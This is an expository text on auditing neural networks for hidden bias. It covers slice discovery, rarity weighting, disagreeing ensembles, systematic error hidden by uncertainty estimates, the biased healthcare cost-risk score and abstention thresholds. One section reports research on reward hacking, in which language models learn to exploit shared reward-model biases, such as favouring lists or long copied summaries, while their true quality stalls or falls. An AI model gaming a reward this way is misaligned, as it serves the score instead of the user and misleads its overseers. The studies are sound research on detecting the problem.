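The simplest version uses the audited network's own features instead of a separate model. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used these features to cluster images of collapsed lungs, then compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error one, a difference a radiologist would easily notice. The same method failed on the limb X-rays, where degenerative disease appeared in 12% of the high-error cluster and 8% of the low-error one. Clustering can only separate a subgroup if the network's features reflect what distinguishes it.

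Eyuboglu and colleagues also built a test of slice discovery with 1,235 combinations of a dataset, a model and a known weak slice. The slices were rare subclasses, cases that contradicted a correlation, or subclasses with many wrong labels. Their method, Domino, found the slice in 36% of the combinations, while earlier methods found it in at most 23%. Since even Domino missed almost two thirds of the known weak slices, a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a network is fair.

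Newer methods try to explain the errors more reliably. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue in *CB-SLICE* that Domino's descriptions come from an outside model and may have little to do with why the audited network failed. Their method needs a concept bottleneck network, which first predicts readable concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", then predicts the class from those concepts alone. The method changes one predicted concept at a time and measures how much the class probabilities move. It then clusters the network's errors by the concepts that move those probabilities most.

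CB-SLICE also ranks the clusters for human review. One part of the ranking measures whether the errors in a cluster have the same wrong answer:

coherence = 1 − H(p) / log L

where H(p) is the entropy of the wrong answers and L is the number of classes. If the network had mistaken every case in a cluster for the same disease, the coherence would be 1. The ranking also favours clusters whose members have similar concept scores, and it penalises very small clusters.

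Konforti and colleagues report that CB-SLICE recovers known biases better than leading earlier methods across several benchmarks. However, it requires a special type of network and training data with concept labels, so an auditor can't apply it to an ordinary network that a hospital has bought. It also can't give "chest drain" as the explanation if that isn't on the list of concepts.

Comparisons between these methods still measure success narrowly. As *GH-ESD* (2025) explains, researchers usually take the ten examples that best match a discovered slice and count how many belong to the known slice. A method can therefore get a perfect score by finding ten members of a group of thousands. These tests also use biases that researchers already know about, while an auditor wants to find new ones.

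*ConceptScope* (2025) offers some evidence that unknown biases are common. It searches a dataset for concepts that often accompany a class, instead of starting from a network's errors. It found an average of 2.45 such concepts per class across image collections including ImageNet, many of them previously unrecognised. For example, photographs of ice rinks were often from New York City. A network can learn to use such a correlation as a shortcut, but the auditor still has to check whether a particular network does.

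### Measuring how rare a case is

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Algorithmic Bias through Learned Latent Structure* (2019), Amini, Soleimany and colleagues proposed looking directly for unusual training examples. They trained a network to detect faces and also to compress each face into a short list of numbers, from which a second network could reconstruct it. The second network can reconstruct faces well only if the numbers capture visible features such as skin tone, hair and the direction of the head.

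For each of these numbers z_i, the program counts how common its value is among the training faces. A face x then receives the weight

W(x) ∝ Π 1 / (Q_i(z_i) + α)

where Q_i is the share of faces with a similar value and α limits how much rarity counts. Suppose there are two numbers, and a typical face has values that 40% of faces share, while an unusual face has values that only 2% share. With α = 0.01, the unusual face gets about 187 times the weight of the typical one. With α = 0.1, it gets 17 times the weight.

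In a collection of celebrity portraits, the ten faces with the highest weights had features such as headwear, glasses, a tilted gaze, shadows and darker skin. The ten with the lowest weights looked much alike. Amini and colleagues then showed the network the high-weight faces more often in training and tested it on photographs of 1,270 members of African and European parliaments. Average accuracy rose from 95.1% to 97.4%, and the standard deviation of accuracy across the four combinations of sex and skin tone fell from 5.4 to 3.1 percentage points. This suggests that some of the high-weight faces belonged to groups for which the network had been less accurate. Accuracy for darker-skinned men improved but never reached the level for lighter-skinned men.

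The formula treats the numbers as independent, so it can miss a rare combination of common features. Suppose half of the patients in a dataset are women and half are over 65, but only 1% are women over 65. If one number represents sex and the other age, every patient gets the same weight, including the women over 65. The model may also predict correctly for rare patients, just as it may for patients far from the training data.

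Stone adjusted training on CIFAR-10S using either rarity or uncertainty, and neither was clearly better. One measure was how unevenly the network assigned each class to colour and grey copies of the same test photographs, where 0 is ideal. Uncertainty reduced this from 0.074 to 0.037, but rarity raised it to 0.167. Rarity did more to reduce the average gap in correct recognition between colour and grey copies, which fell from 13.1 to 6.9 points with rarity and to 12.1 with uncertainty.

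### Training networks to disagree

An ordinary ensemble may not expose a shortcut, because its members tend to learn the same rule, the easiest one that fits the data. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) instead trained networks to learn different rules. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, one network could learn to recognise the animals and another the backgrounds. Both would classify the training photographs correctly, but they would disagree about a photograph of a cow on sand.

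DivDis uses one network with two or more output layers, called heads. Each head learns to give the right answers on the labelled training data. Training also applies the heads to unlabelled data from another source and penalises the mutual information between their answers, which measures how well one head's answers predict another's.

The penalty is on mutual information, which is zero only when knowing one head's answer doesn't help to predict the other's. Two heads that always gave opposite answers, "cow" from one and "camel" from the other, could both still be using only the background. Their mutual information would be 1 bit if the two answers were equally common, the same as if they always agreed.

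After training, a person labels the few unlabelled cases on which the heads disagree most. Lee and colleagues labelled 16 such cases and kept the head that was right most often. A person can also look at a heat map of the image regions that influence each head. In one test, every image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a vehicle, and either one predicted the label. A heat map for a single image showed that one head used the digit and the other used the vehicle.

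The main test used photographs of birds. In training, every waterbird had water behind it and every landbird had land. The table shows accuracy for the worst combination of bird and background:

| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble of two | 34.8% |
| Better member of that ensemble, chosen with new labels | 36.0% |
| Better head from DivDis | 82.4% |

Choosing the better member of the ordinary ensemble hardly helped, which suggests that both members had learned to use the background. DivDis was less successful on celebrity portraits. When developers tuned each method without group labels, DivDis reached 55.0% accuracy on the worst group, which was better than the 24% to 41% of three competing methods but not much better than guessing.

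DivDis also needs unlabelled data in which the shortcut sometimes fails. If every available photograph shows a cow on grass or a camel on sand, a rule based on the animal and a rule based on the background give the same answers. The heads also won't differ if only one rule fits the training data. Lee and colleagues designed the method to train better networks, so using it to audit an existing network takes an extra step. The two heads show which rules the training data allow, but not which one the existing network learned. To find out, the auditor can run that network on the cases where the heads disagree and see which head it matches.

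### Confirming that a cluster is a real bias

All four methods produce examples, and a person has to work out what the examples have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how well people do this. They showed groups of images to 15 computer science students and asked them to describe where an object-detection network did badly. The researchers then found new images that matched each description and checked whether the network was at least 20 percentage points less accurate on them:

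| Source of the images | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot, a slice discovery method | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino was significantly better than random errors. The measurements were also rough, because some descriptions had only 15 matching images. At an accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error is then about 25 points, larger than the gap that counted as correct.

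The number of images in a cluster that matched a description had almost no correlation with whether the description was correct, so a group that looked convincing was no more likely to be real. Slice discovery methods select errors, so a cluster may contain the few photographs of broccoli on pizza that the network got wrong and leave out many that it got right. Three students looked at each cluster, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the clusters.

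An auditor should therefore treat a cluster as a suggestion and test it on new cases:

1. Write a description that another person could apply, such as "collapsed lung without a chest drain".
2. Collect new cases that match the description, without looking at the network's answers.
3. Compare the error rate with that of other cases with the same diagnosis, and calculate the margin of error.
4. Look for a second effect that the suspected cause would predict.

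The last step helps distinguish a shortcut from a difficult group. Patients without drains might have smaller collapses, which are harder to see. But if the network uses drains as a shortcut, it should also raise more false alarms for patients who have a drain but no collapsed lung. A difference in difficulty would not explain those false alarms.

Collecting enough cases can take a lot of labelling. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) studied drains in CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays with no drain labels. The researchers trained a second network on a subset that others had labelled for drains, applied it to all the frontal X-rays, and kept only those with very high or very low scores. This allows a large comparison, but the drain network's ranking score was 0.84 on a test set of only 60 images, so some labels are probably wrong. Discarding the unclear images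 may also remove patients whose drains are hard to see.

An auditor can label fewer cases by choosing them carefully. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this on models that detect toxic comments. A person labels whether a comment belongs to a suspected slice, a program is trained on those labels, and the person then labels the comments about which the program is least certain. This could match the accuracy of labelling the full training set.

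### When the signal disappears

These searches need training examples where the shortcut fails, and there are few of these when the shortcut is strong. Suppose a training set has 10,000 images of collapsed lungs. If 95% show drains, there are 500 exceptions, but if 99.9% do, there are only ten. A large network can memorise those ten images while using drains for the rest. Its uncertainty about the ten could then be low, even though it would miss collapsed lungs in future patients without drains.

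*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that, in experiments with planted shortcuts, networks often memorised the exceptions in the training data and classified all of them correctly. Their accuracy on the same kinds of exception in test data could be almost zero. An auditor should therefore rank held-out cases rather than training cases.

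Held-out data from the same source may not help much either, because exceptions are as rare there as in the training data. Stone tested a network on images of digits with several planted cues, including colour and background. Its accuracy was 94.7% on held-out images with the same cues as the training data and 35.0% on images with random cues. If a shortcut holds for 99.9% of patients, a held-out set of 1,000 would include about one exception. Even if the network were very uncertain about that patient, an auditor could not find a pattern from one case.

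Ensemble members don't always disagree less when a shortcut is stronger. *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (2025) measured the uncertainty of ensembles of three networks trained on handwritten digits. When half of the training images had a colour that revealed the digit, accuracy was 95%. When all of them did, accuracy fell to 41%, but epistemic uncertainty was still high. With another planted cue, the members disagreed noticeably only when the shortcut was strong.

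The difference may depend on how an exception appears to a network that uses the shortcut. An image with an unusual combination of features may be unlike anything in the training data, so the members of an ensemble can give different answers. But if the networks detect collapsed lungs by the presence of a chest drain, a collapsed lung without one may look to them like a healthy chest, which is among the most common images in the training data. All the members could then confidently give the same wrong answer.

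Wrong labels can hide a problem in a similar way. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) searches for badly labelled groups by comparing a network's predictions with the labels. It reports that this underestimates severe bias when the network has learned to reproduce the wrong labels. Disagreement with the labels can also mean that a group is harder to predict, so experts still need to check some cases.

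To search for a strong shortcut, an auditor needs data in which the suspected cue and the diagnosis don't always occur together. For collapsed lungs, the hospital could collect X-rays that the emergency department took before anyone inserted a drain. If the hospital doesn't yet suspect a particular cue, it could reasonably start with X-rays from a hospital with different equipment and routines.

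## Biases that uncertainty estimates miss

Networks can agree on a wrong answer even if none of them has learned a shortcut. The developer may have trained them all with the same restrictions or on the same wrong labels.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

Suppose the true average hospital stay for a certain kind of patient is 10 days, and five networks predict 12.0, 12.1, 11.9, 12.0 and 12.0 days. The standard deviation of the predictions is 0.06 days, but their average is 2 days too high. Training more networks of the same kind would only reduce the uncertainty around 12 days.

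The expected squared error has three parts, and disagreement measures only one of them. Let a new patient's stay be y = f + ε, where f is the true average for such patients and ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ². Let f̂ be the prediction of one network, picked at random from all those that the developer might have trained, and let f̄ be the average of these predictions. Then

y − f̂ = ε + (f − f̄) + (f̄ − f̂)

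Squaring this and taking the average gives the three squares plus their cross terms. The cross terms average to zero, because the noise is independent of the network and both ε and f̄ − f̂ have mean zero. This leaves

E[(y − f̂)²] = σ² + (f − f̄)² + E[(f̂ − f̄)²]

The terms on the right are the noise, the squared systematic error and the variance between networks. In the example, with a noise variance of 1, they are 1, 4 and 0.004, so the ensemble's disagreement accounts for less than 0.1% of the expected error.

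Regularisation can raise the systematic error while lowering the disagreement. Suppose the training data contain 20 patients from group B, whose true average stay is 8 days, and thousands from group A, whose average is 5. If individual stays have a variance of 4, and a model used only the 20 patients to predict group B's average, its predictions would have a variance of 4/20 = 0.2 across training sets.

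A heavily regularised model might instead predict the midpoint between the two groups' averages, about 6.5 days. Its variance would be only 0.05, but its systematic error of 1.5 days would raise the expected squared error for the group's average from 0.2 to 2.3. A group with little data therefore doesn't always have high uncertainty, because the developer's settings may pull every version of the model towards the majority.

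### How systematic error turns into noise

A regression network that also predicts a variance may report its own systematic error as noise. For a network that predicts a mean μ and a variance s, the average of the usual loss over many similar patients is

½ log s + (σ² + (f − μ)²) / (2s)

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives the variance with the lowest loss:

s = σ² + (f − μ)²

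If the noise variance is 1 and a network predicts 12 instead of 10, the learned variance is 1 + 2² = 5. For the five networks together, the standard formula gives an aleatoric part of 5.004 and an epistemic part of 0.004. A hospital that took this split literally would conclude that it could reduce almost none of the uncertainty, although a better model could remove about four fifths of it.

The total variance of 5 is still useful, since it gives a 90% interval around 12 that runs from 8.3 to 15.7 days. If the noise follows a normal distribution, this interval contains about 95% of the actual stays, so a coverage test would not detect the error. The pulls would average about 0.9 instead of 0, which reveals it. But if the networks predicted 2 days too many for some patients and 2 days too few for others, the average pull could be zero and would miss the error too.

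The learned variance includes a systematic error only if the network also makes that error on the training data. A network that has memorised its training examples makes almost no errors on them, so its learned variance can be far too small.

### Comparing an ensemble with the truth

Jiménez and colleagues demonstrated both effects with their simulated curve:

y = sin(1 / (5(x + 0.16)³)) + noise

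Here x lies between 0 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of x². Below x = 0.4, the curve goes through more than seven waves and the noise is low, but fewer than a fifth of the training examples fall there. Above 0.4, the curve covers only about a sixth of a wave, and the noise is much higher.

An ensemble of ten networks failed to learn the waves in the curve. It estimated high noise in a region that had almost none, and its epistemic uncertainty there was low. When the training set grew from 50 to 500 examples, the networks agreed more closely but still overestimated the noise in that region. Five hundred examples are few for such a curve, so this doesn't show that the error would persist with a very large dataset.

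Ensembles also miss part of the variance. The members of an ordinary ensemble all learn from one dataset, so their disagreement doesn't show how the predictions would change if the networks were trained on different patients. Suppose two networks trained on one sample of patients predict 4 and 6 days, and two trained on another sample predict 8 and 10. The variance of all four predictions is 5, but a hospital with only one of the samples would measure a variance of 1.

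To measure the full variance, Jiménez and colleagues built what they call a reference distribution. They drew 20 datasets from the known curve and trained ten networks on each, with different starting weights, which gave 200 networks. The table compares the variance that several methods reported with the square of their average distance from the true curve, for 100 training examples:

| Method | Reported epistemic variance | Average systematic error, squared |
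|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.022 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.036 |
| Variational network | 0.079 | 0.016 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.018 |
| Reference distribution | 0.041 | 0.007 |

The deep ensemble's variance estimate was about a sixth of the reference variance and about a third of the ensemble's squared systematic error.

Researchers can't draw new datasets at will from real data, so Jiménez and colleagues split the records of 1.2 million New York taxi trips into 100 separate parts and trained five networks on each. The predicted log durations had a variance of 0.0129, of which 0.0096 came from differences between networks trained on the same part. A deep ensemble trained on 1% of the records gave an estimate of 0.0083, close to the 0.0096. Its average noise estimate was almost exactly right, so systematic error distorted the results much less than on the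 artificial curve. However, the noise estimates were worse where the predictions were worst.

Jiménez and colleagues advise users in safety-critical work to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds on the uncertainty that better data or models could remove. This is sensible for ensembles and dropout, but it doesn't hold for every method. In their own results, the Laplace approximation gave about 100 times the reference variance, far too high to be a lower bound, and its estimates differed widely between repeated runs.

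### Epistemic calibration

A reference distribution measures only variance. To measure systematic error, an auditor needs some information about the truth, and Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, proposes getting it from labelled cases. The paper covers classification with two classes. It defines an ensemble as epistemically calibrated if, for every possible combination Ψ of the members' outputs,

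P(y = 1 | the members output Ψ) = average of Ψ

Suppose both members of an ensemble give one group of patients a 70% chance of disease. For a second group of the same size, one member outputs 50% and the other 90%, so the average is again 70%. If 80% of the first group and 60% of the second have the disease, the overall rate is 70% and the average prediction is calibrated. The ensemble is not epistemically calibrated, because that would require a disease rate of 70% in each group.

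Hoarau's main theorem is that in an epistemically calibrated ensemble, the spread of the outputs adds no information about the outcome beyond the average. To see why, suppose 70% of patients have the disease whenever the average is 70%, whatever the spread. Knowing the spread then can't change that figure, so the spread can't indicate the ensemble's systematic error. An ensemble must therefore fail this condition for sorting patients by spread to reveal errors that the average hides.

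The test relies on an identity. If r is the actual disease rate among patients with the same outputs, φ is a member's output and φ̄ is the average output, then

average of (r − φ)² = (r − φ̄)² + variance of φ

The ensemble is epistemically calibrated when the left side equals the variance. Hoarau's measure, the expected epistemic calibration error, bins test cases with similar combinations of outputs and averages the difference between the left side and the variance.

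By the identity, this difference equals the squared gap between the disease rate and the average prediction, so the measure can detect an error that all the members share. If every member predicts 20% but 40% of the patients have the disease, the left side is 0.04 and the variance is zero. But like the ECE and the Brier score, the measure doesn't test whether the spread is the right size, because the variance cancels out.

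Hoarau says the result complements the argument of Jiménez and colleagues rather than refuting it. Jiménez and colleagues define bias as the distance between the prediction and the true probability for each input, while Hoarau averages over all inputs that receive the same outputs. Suppose every member of an ensemble outputs 70% for 900 patients in group A, of whom 68% have the disease, and for 100 patients in group B, of whom 88% do. The overall rate is 70%, so the ensemble shows no bias under Hoarau's definition, although its prediction for group B is 18 points too low.

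In Hoarau's experiments, Monte Carlo dropout did well on two-class versions of CIFAR-10. Random forests, which average many decision trees, did worst among the methods that suit the definition. The measure needs a lot of data. In a simulation with an ensemble of ten, it worked best with about 200 bins for 10,000 labelled test cases. A hospital with a few hundred labelled patients would learn more by comparing average predictions with disease rates in each group.

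### When the labels are wrong

All these tests compare predictions with labels, so an error in the labels can pass every one of them. Suppose the patients in the first example really stay 10 days on average, but staff record their discharges two days late. The networks learn to predict 12. They agree with each other, and prediction sets contain the recorded stay at the chosen rate. Because the predictions match the records, the learned variance is 1 and doesn't reflect the 2-day error. In the first example, the error was in the model's predictions and raised the learned variance to 5.

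*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) documented such an error in a commercial risk score that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The error came from the choice of label, so a neural network trained on the same label could have it too, although the study did not examine neural networks or measure uncertainty.

The program was meant for patients with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted future healthcare costs, and did so well for both races. Chicago Booth's account of the study, *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, reports that black and white patients with the same score had similar costs. A calibration test by race that used the algorithm's own label, cost, would therefore have found nothing wrong.

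Cost was a poor measure of need because black patients received less care for the same level of illness. On average, black patients in the study's data had 58% more active chronic illnesses than white patients (1.90 compared with 1.20), but their costs were only 12% higher.

Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing the algorithm's scores with health information that it did not predict, including diagnoses, laboratory results and blood pressure. They used the records of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. The health system automatically selected patients for the program if their scores were above the 97th percentile. At that threshold, black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8.

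The count of illnesses is also flawed, because doctors can't record an illness in someone they rarely see. This would make the true gap larger than the measured one. Laboratory results depend less on a doctor's judgement, and they also showed that black patients were sicker at the same score.

Removing the disparity would have raised the share of black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the bias in a national dataset of more than 3.5 million patients. According to Chicago Booth, the manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined costs with the number of active chronic illnesses, which reduced one measure of the bias by 86%. More records with the old label would only have improved the predictions of cost.

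### Reward models that share a mistake

Reward models, which score answers during language model training, can have a similar problem. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to score the preferred answer higher. Training then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, the language model will probably learn to write more answers of that kind. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises but the answers don't improve.

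Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether ensembles prevent this. At each of three sizes, they trained five copies of a language model from scratch with different random starting points. They then turned each copy into a reward model five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The reward models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out human comparisons, but their scores disagreed much more on answers selected for a high score from one of them, especially when the reward models came from different original copies.

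One test selected the best of several summaries of Reddit posts. A larger reward model then judged how often the selected summary was better than one from the language model before this selection:

| Reward model used for selection | Wins |
|---|---|
| Single model, on average | 85.3% |
| Ensemble of five from the same original copy | 87.3% |
| Ensemble of five from different original copies | 90% |

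The ensembles helped, and those whose members were more independent helped more. But Eisenstein and colleagues found five changes in the language models' answers that ensembles did not prevent. After training for helpfulness, about half of the answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. After training on human preferences, the models' summaries were twice as long and copied longer passages from the original post. After training for factual accuracy, the summaries were shorter and left out numbers.

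Disagreement between the reward models did not reveal these problems because all of them gave such answers high scores. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moved the answers far from the human comparisons, into a region where all the models extrapolated in the same wrong direction. Their models are now old, but newer research has found the same limit.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several language models judged another model's answers as it learned to solve school mathematics problems. The learning model's accuracy rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the judges' combined score kept rising. The same happened with a single judge.

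*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that adding reward models to an ensemble helps when they have no shared bias. With n reward models, the expected true quality of the trained language model's answers approaches the best achievable level, and the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the reward models do share a bias, training approaches the language model that is best according to their biased average.

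Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much a group of judges is worth. If J judges have errors of equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Four judges in one of their tests were worth only about 1.5. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, and at that correlation even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than two.

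If all the judges share an error, nobody can identify it from their scores alone. Suppose every judge gives 8 points to an answer with a list and 6 to an answer without one. The first answer may be 2 points better, or the two may be equally good and every judge may overrate lists by 2 points. The scores and the disagreement between judges are identical either way, so no calculation that uses only them can distinguish the two cases.

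Searching through more answers makes the problem worse, because the highest score is more likely to belong to an answer that the judges overrate. If the errors have roughly normal tails, the expected overestimate for the best-scoring of K answers is at most √(2v log K), apart from any constant offset, where v is an upper bound on the variance of the judges' average error. Going from 2 answers to 32 multiplies this limit by about 2.2.

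In one experiment, a very small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems, and five judges scored them. Using all five judges instead of one added 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8) to the share of problems for which they selected a correct answer. But selecting answers by the judges' average score gave a correct answer for only 10% of the problems, while 37% had at least one correct answer among the 32. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the judges clearly did better than the average.

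### Checks that use outside evidence

The most direct check is to use a label from a different source, such as a biopsy instead of a radiologist's opinion, or a laboratory value instead of a bill. A few cases can be enough, because averaging reduces noise but not systematic error. With a noise variance of 1, the average of four correctly recorded hospital stays has a standard error of half a day, small enough to reveal a 2-day error. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, an auditor needs about 70 patients from a group to measure an accuracy near 75% to within 10 percentage points.

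The new label can also have errors. Afrin and Shihab show that if an auditor measures several judges against one noisy standard, the noise in the standard cannot be distinguished from an error that all the judges share. They propose using two standards with independent errors and keeping only the part of the judges' apparent error that is common to both comparisons. In a simulation, the resulting estimate was within 0.002 of the true variance of 0.625 at every level of noise.

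Independence is harder to achieve with real judges. When Afrin and Shihab used two language models from different families as standards, the two models' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended questions. A second language model is therefore a poor substitute for an exact check, such as comparing a final answer with the known solution.

Data from another hospital can expose a shortcut, but the new data will contain the same error if both hospitals use the same flawed label. The risk score could have predicted costs accurately in every health system in the country and still measured need incorrectly.

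Comparing different kinds of models can reveal errors that come from how a developer trained them. Changing only the random starting weights is a weak version of this check, as the reward models showed. A stronger check changes the design, the pretraining data and the strength of the regularisation. In the example with 20 patients from group B, weaker regularisation that gave those patients 80% of the weight would move the prediction from 6.5 days to 7.4. A steady shift in one direction like this is a sign of systematic error. If the predictions don't move, the models may still share an error from their labels.

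Knowledge of the subject can suggest which label to doubt before anyone collects new data. A 2020 article by Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, recommends drawing a diagram of what causes what. For the risk score, the diagram would include access to care, which the data did not record. The auditor would ask how access depends on ethnicity and how it affects costs. Kusner and Loftus warn that many diagrams can fit the same data, so choosing between them takes experiments or expert knowledge.

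An auditor can also calculate how much an unrecorded cause might matter. Suppose experts estimate that black patients receive 20% less care than white patients with the same illnesses, and suppose costs are proportional to the number of illnesses. Black patients would then have 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many illnesses as white patients with the same predicted cost, or 25% more. This rough estimate requires no access to the algorithm, and it is close to the 26% difference that Obermeyer and colleagues measured at the program's threshold.

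## Deciding what to do with uncertain predictions

Once an audit has flagged a prediction or a group of patients, the hospital can withhold the prediction, refer the patient to a doctor or another test, collect more data, retrain the network, or stop using it for that purpose. The best option depends on the cause of the problem:

| Finding | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| Uncertain predictions for patients whom doctors diagnose better | Withhold the predictions and refer the patients |
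| Noisy measurements | Use a better or additional test |
| Too few training examples from a group | Collect more, then retrain |
| A shortcut | Collect cases that contradict it, then retrain |
| Wrong labels | Get labels from another source, then retrain |
| Frequent errors that no uncertainty score picks out | Stop using the network for that group until it works |

### Setting an abstention threshold

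Withholding a prediction makes sense when the expected loss from a mistake is greater than the loss from a referral. Chow's rule, from 1970, turns this into a threshold. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a referral has a loss of c, using an answer with probability p of being right has an expected loss of 1 − p. A hospital should use the answer if p is above 1 − c and refer the patient otherwise. With c = 0.2, the threshold is 80%.

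The referral cost should include the doctor's own mistakes. If the appointment costs 0.1 and the doctor misdiagnoses 10% of the referred patients, c is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. If the doctor misdiagnoses 30% of them, c is 0.4, and the hospital should use any answer to which the model gives a probability above 60%.

Some mistakes are usually worse than others. Suppose we assign a loss of 100 to a missed disease, 10 to a false alarm and 2 to a referral. For a patient with a probability p of disease, the expected loss is 100p for "healthy", 10(1 − p) for "diseased" and 2 for a referral. "Healthy" therefore has the lowest expected loss when p is below 2%, "diseased" when p is above 80%, and a referral in between. So a patient should see a doctor even when the network predicts "healthy" with 90% probability.

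The network's probabilities only have to be on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with c = 0.2, it makes no difference whether p is 88% or 96%, because both are above the 80% threshold. Even so, *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) notes that these probabilities are hard to estimate with deep networks.

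Suppose Network 2 from the group table gives every patient in group B 93% confidence but is right for only 75% of them. With a threshold of 80%, the hospital uses the network's predictions for all of them. The expected loss is 0.25 per patient, compared with 0.2 for a referral. If the hospital first corrects the confidence for group B to 75%, it refers the whole group under the same rule. This is the same as withdrawing the network for group B, and it gives the lower expected loss until the network improves.

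A confidence threshold can also miss unfamiliar patients, because softmax confidence can be close to 100% on inputs far from the training data. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes rejecting ambiguous inputs from rejecting novel ones. To catch novel inputs, the hospital needs a separate limit on a measure such as distance from the training data. If doctors have time for only a fixed number of referrals, the hospital can choose its threshold from a curve that plots the error rate against the share of predictions withheld. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes this curve as a common tool.

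### Why abstention can widen gaps between groups

Abstention usually raises average accuracy, but it may do little for the group that needs it most. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five datasets in which networks were known to learn shortcuts. They withheld the least confident predictions and measured the accuracy of the rest in each group. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but the results for the worst group varied:

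- On celebrity portraits, where the task was to identify hair colour and sex was the shortcut, the worst group's accuracy fell as the network withheld more predictions.
- On bird photographs, chest X-rays and online comments, it rose at some thresholds and fell at others.
- On pairs of sentences, where the task was to judge whether one implies the other, withholding half of all predictions raised it from 65% to 75%. The next-worst group improved from 77% to 95%, so the gap between the two grew from 12 points to 20.

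Monte Carlo dropout gave similar results to softmax confidence.

This happens because of how confidence is distributed among right and wrong answers. Jones and colleagues gave each answer a margin, which is its confidence, made negative if the answer is wrong. On their scale for two classes, 50% confidence is 0 and 88% confidence is 1. Withholding every answer below 88% confidence therefore removes the margins between −1 and 1, leaving only the confident right answers and the confident wrong ones.

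In this invented example, the margins in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1:

| Average margin in the group | Accuracy on all cases | Share still answered | Accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 38% | 82% |
| −0.5 | 31% | 38% | 18% |

Abstention cuts the error rate by almost three quarters in the top row but by about two fifths in the middle row, so the middle group's error rate goes from twice the top group's to four times. In the bottom row, abstention removes 78% of the right answers but only 55% of the wrong ones, so accuracy falls. Jones and colleagues proved that for a broad family of symmetric distributions, including the normal, raising the threshold increases accuracy if accuracy starts above 50% and reduces it if accuracy starts below.

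A shortcut can produce the bottom row. In the X-ray task, the network had to detect fluid around the lung, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A network that relies on the tube to detect fluid can be confidently wrong about untreated patients, as with drains and collapsed lungs.

Jones and colleagues then trained networks with GroupDRO, which reduces the loss for the worst group. These networks had similar accuracy in every group before abstaining, and abstention consistently improved accuracy in the worst group. GroupDRO needs group labels for training.

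*Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) proves that when a regression model abstains more, its average squared error falls for every group, provided that its features already contain everything that group membership could add about the outcome. The proof also assumes that the model uses the outcome's true mean and variance given those features. A network that had learned a shortcut would probably fail the first condition, so abstaining more could still increase its error for some groups.

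*Classification with abstention but without disparities* (2021) instead sets rejection rates separately for each group by adjusting the output of an existing model. It treats abstention as a way to get fairness without losing accuracy, although the model answers fewer cases. In the benchmark *FairlyUncertain* (2024), however, ordinary abstention reduced errors but did not make the predictions more balanced between groups. On five of its six fairness measures, the best method never abstained.

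Abstention can also burden a small group by referring too many of its members. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) proposes abstaining only when the evidence rules out every consistent prediction for a subgroup. If a subgroup is merely small, the method relies on the larger groups its members belong to. This avoids referring people just because few others are like them, but it could give wrong answers for a small group that differs from the larger ones.

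A hospital should therefore report, for each group, the share of predictions it withholds and the error rate among the rest. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) reports the share withheld for models that predict how well school pupils will answer questions. At a threshold that withheld about 20% of predictions overall, the share was 19–22% for every gender, but 15–18% in the younger year groups and 22–29% in the older ones. Publishing these shares also makes it harder for an institution to use uncertainty as an excuse not to serve certain people. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns of this practice, which it calls "strategic abstention".

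### Whether people do better on the difficult cases

Referral helps only if the doctor is more accurate than the network on the cases it refers. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) argue that this assumption is often unjustified. They cite earlier research in which most human overrides of an algorithm were no better than random. A few people outperformed the algorithm, but nobody knows how to identify them in advance.

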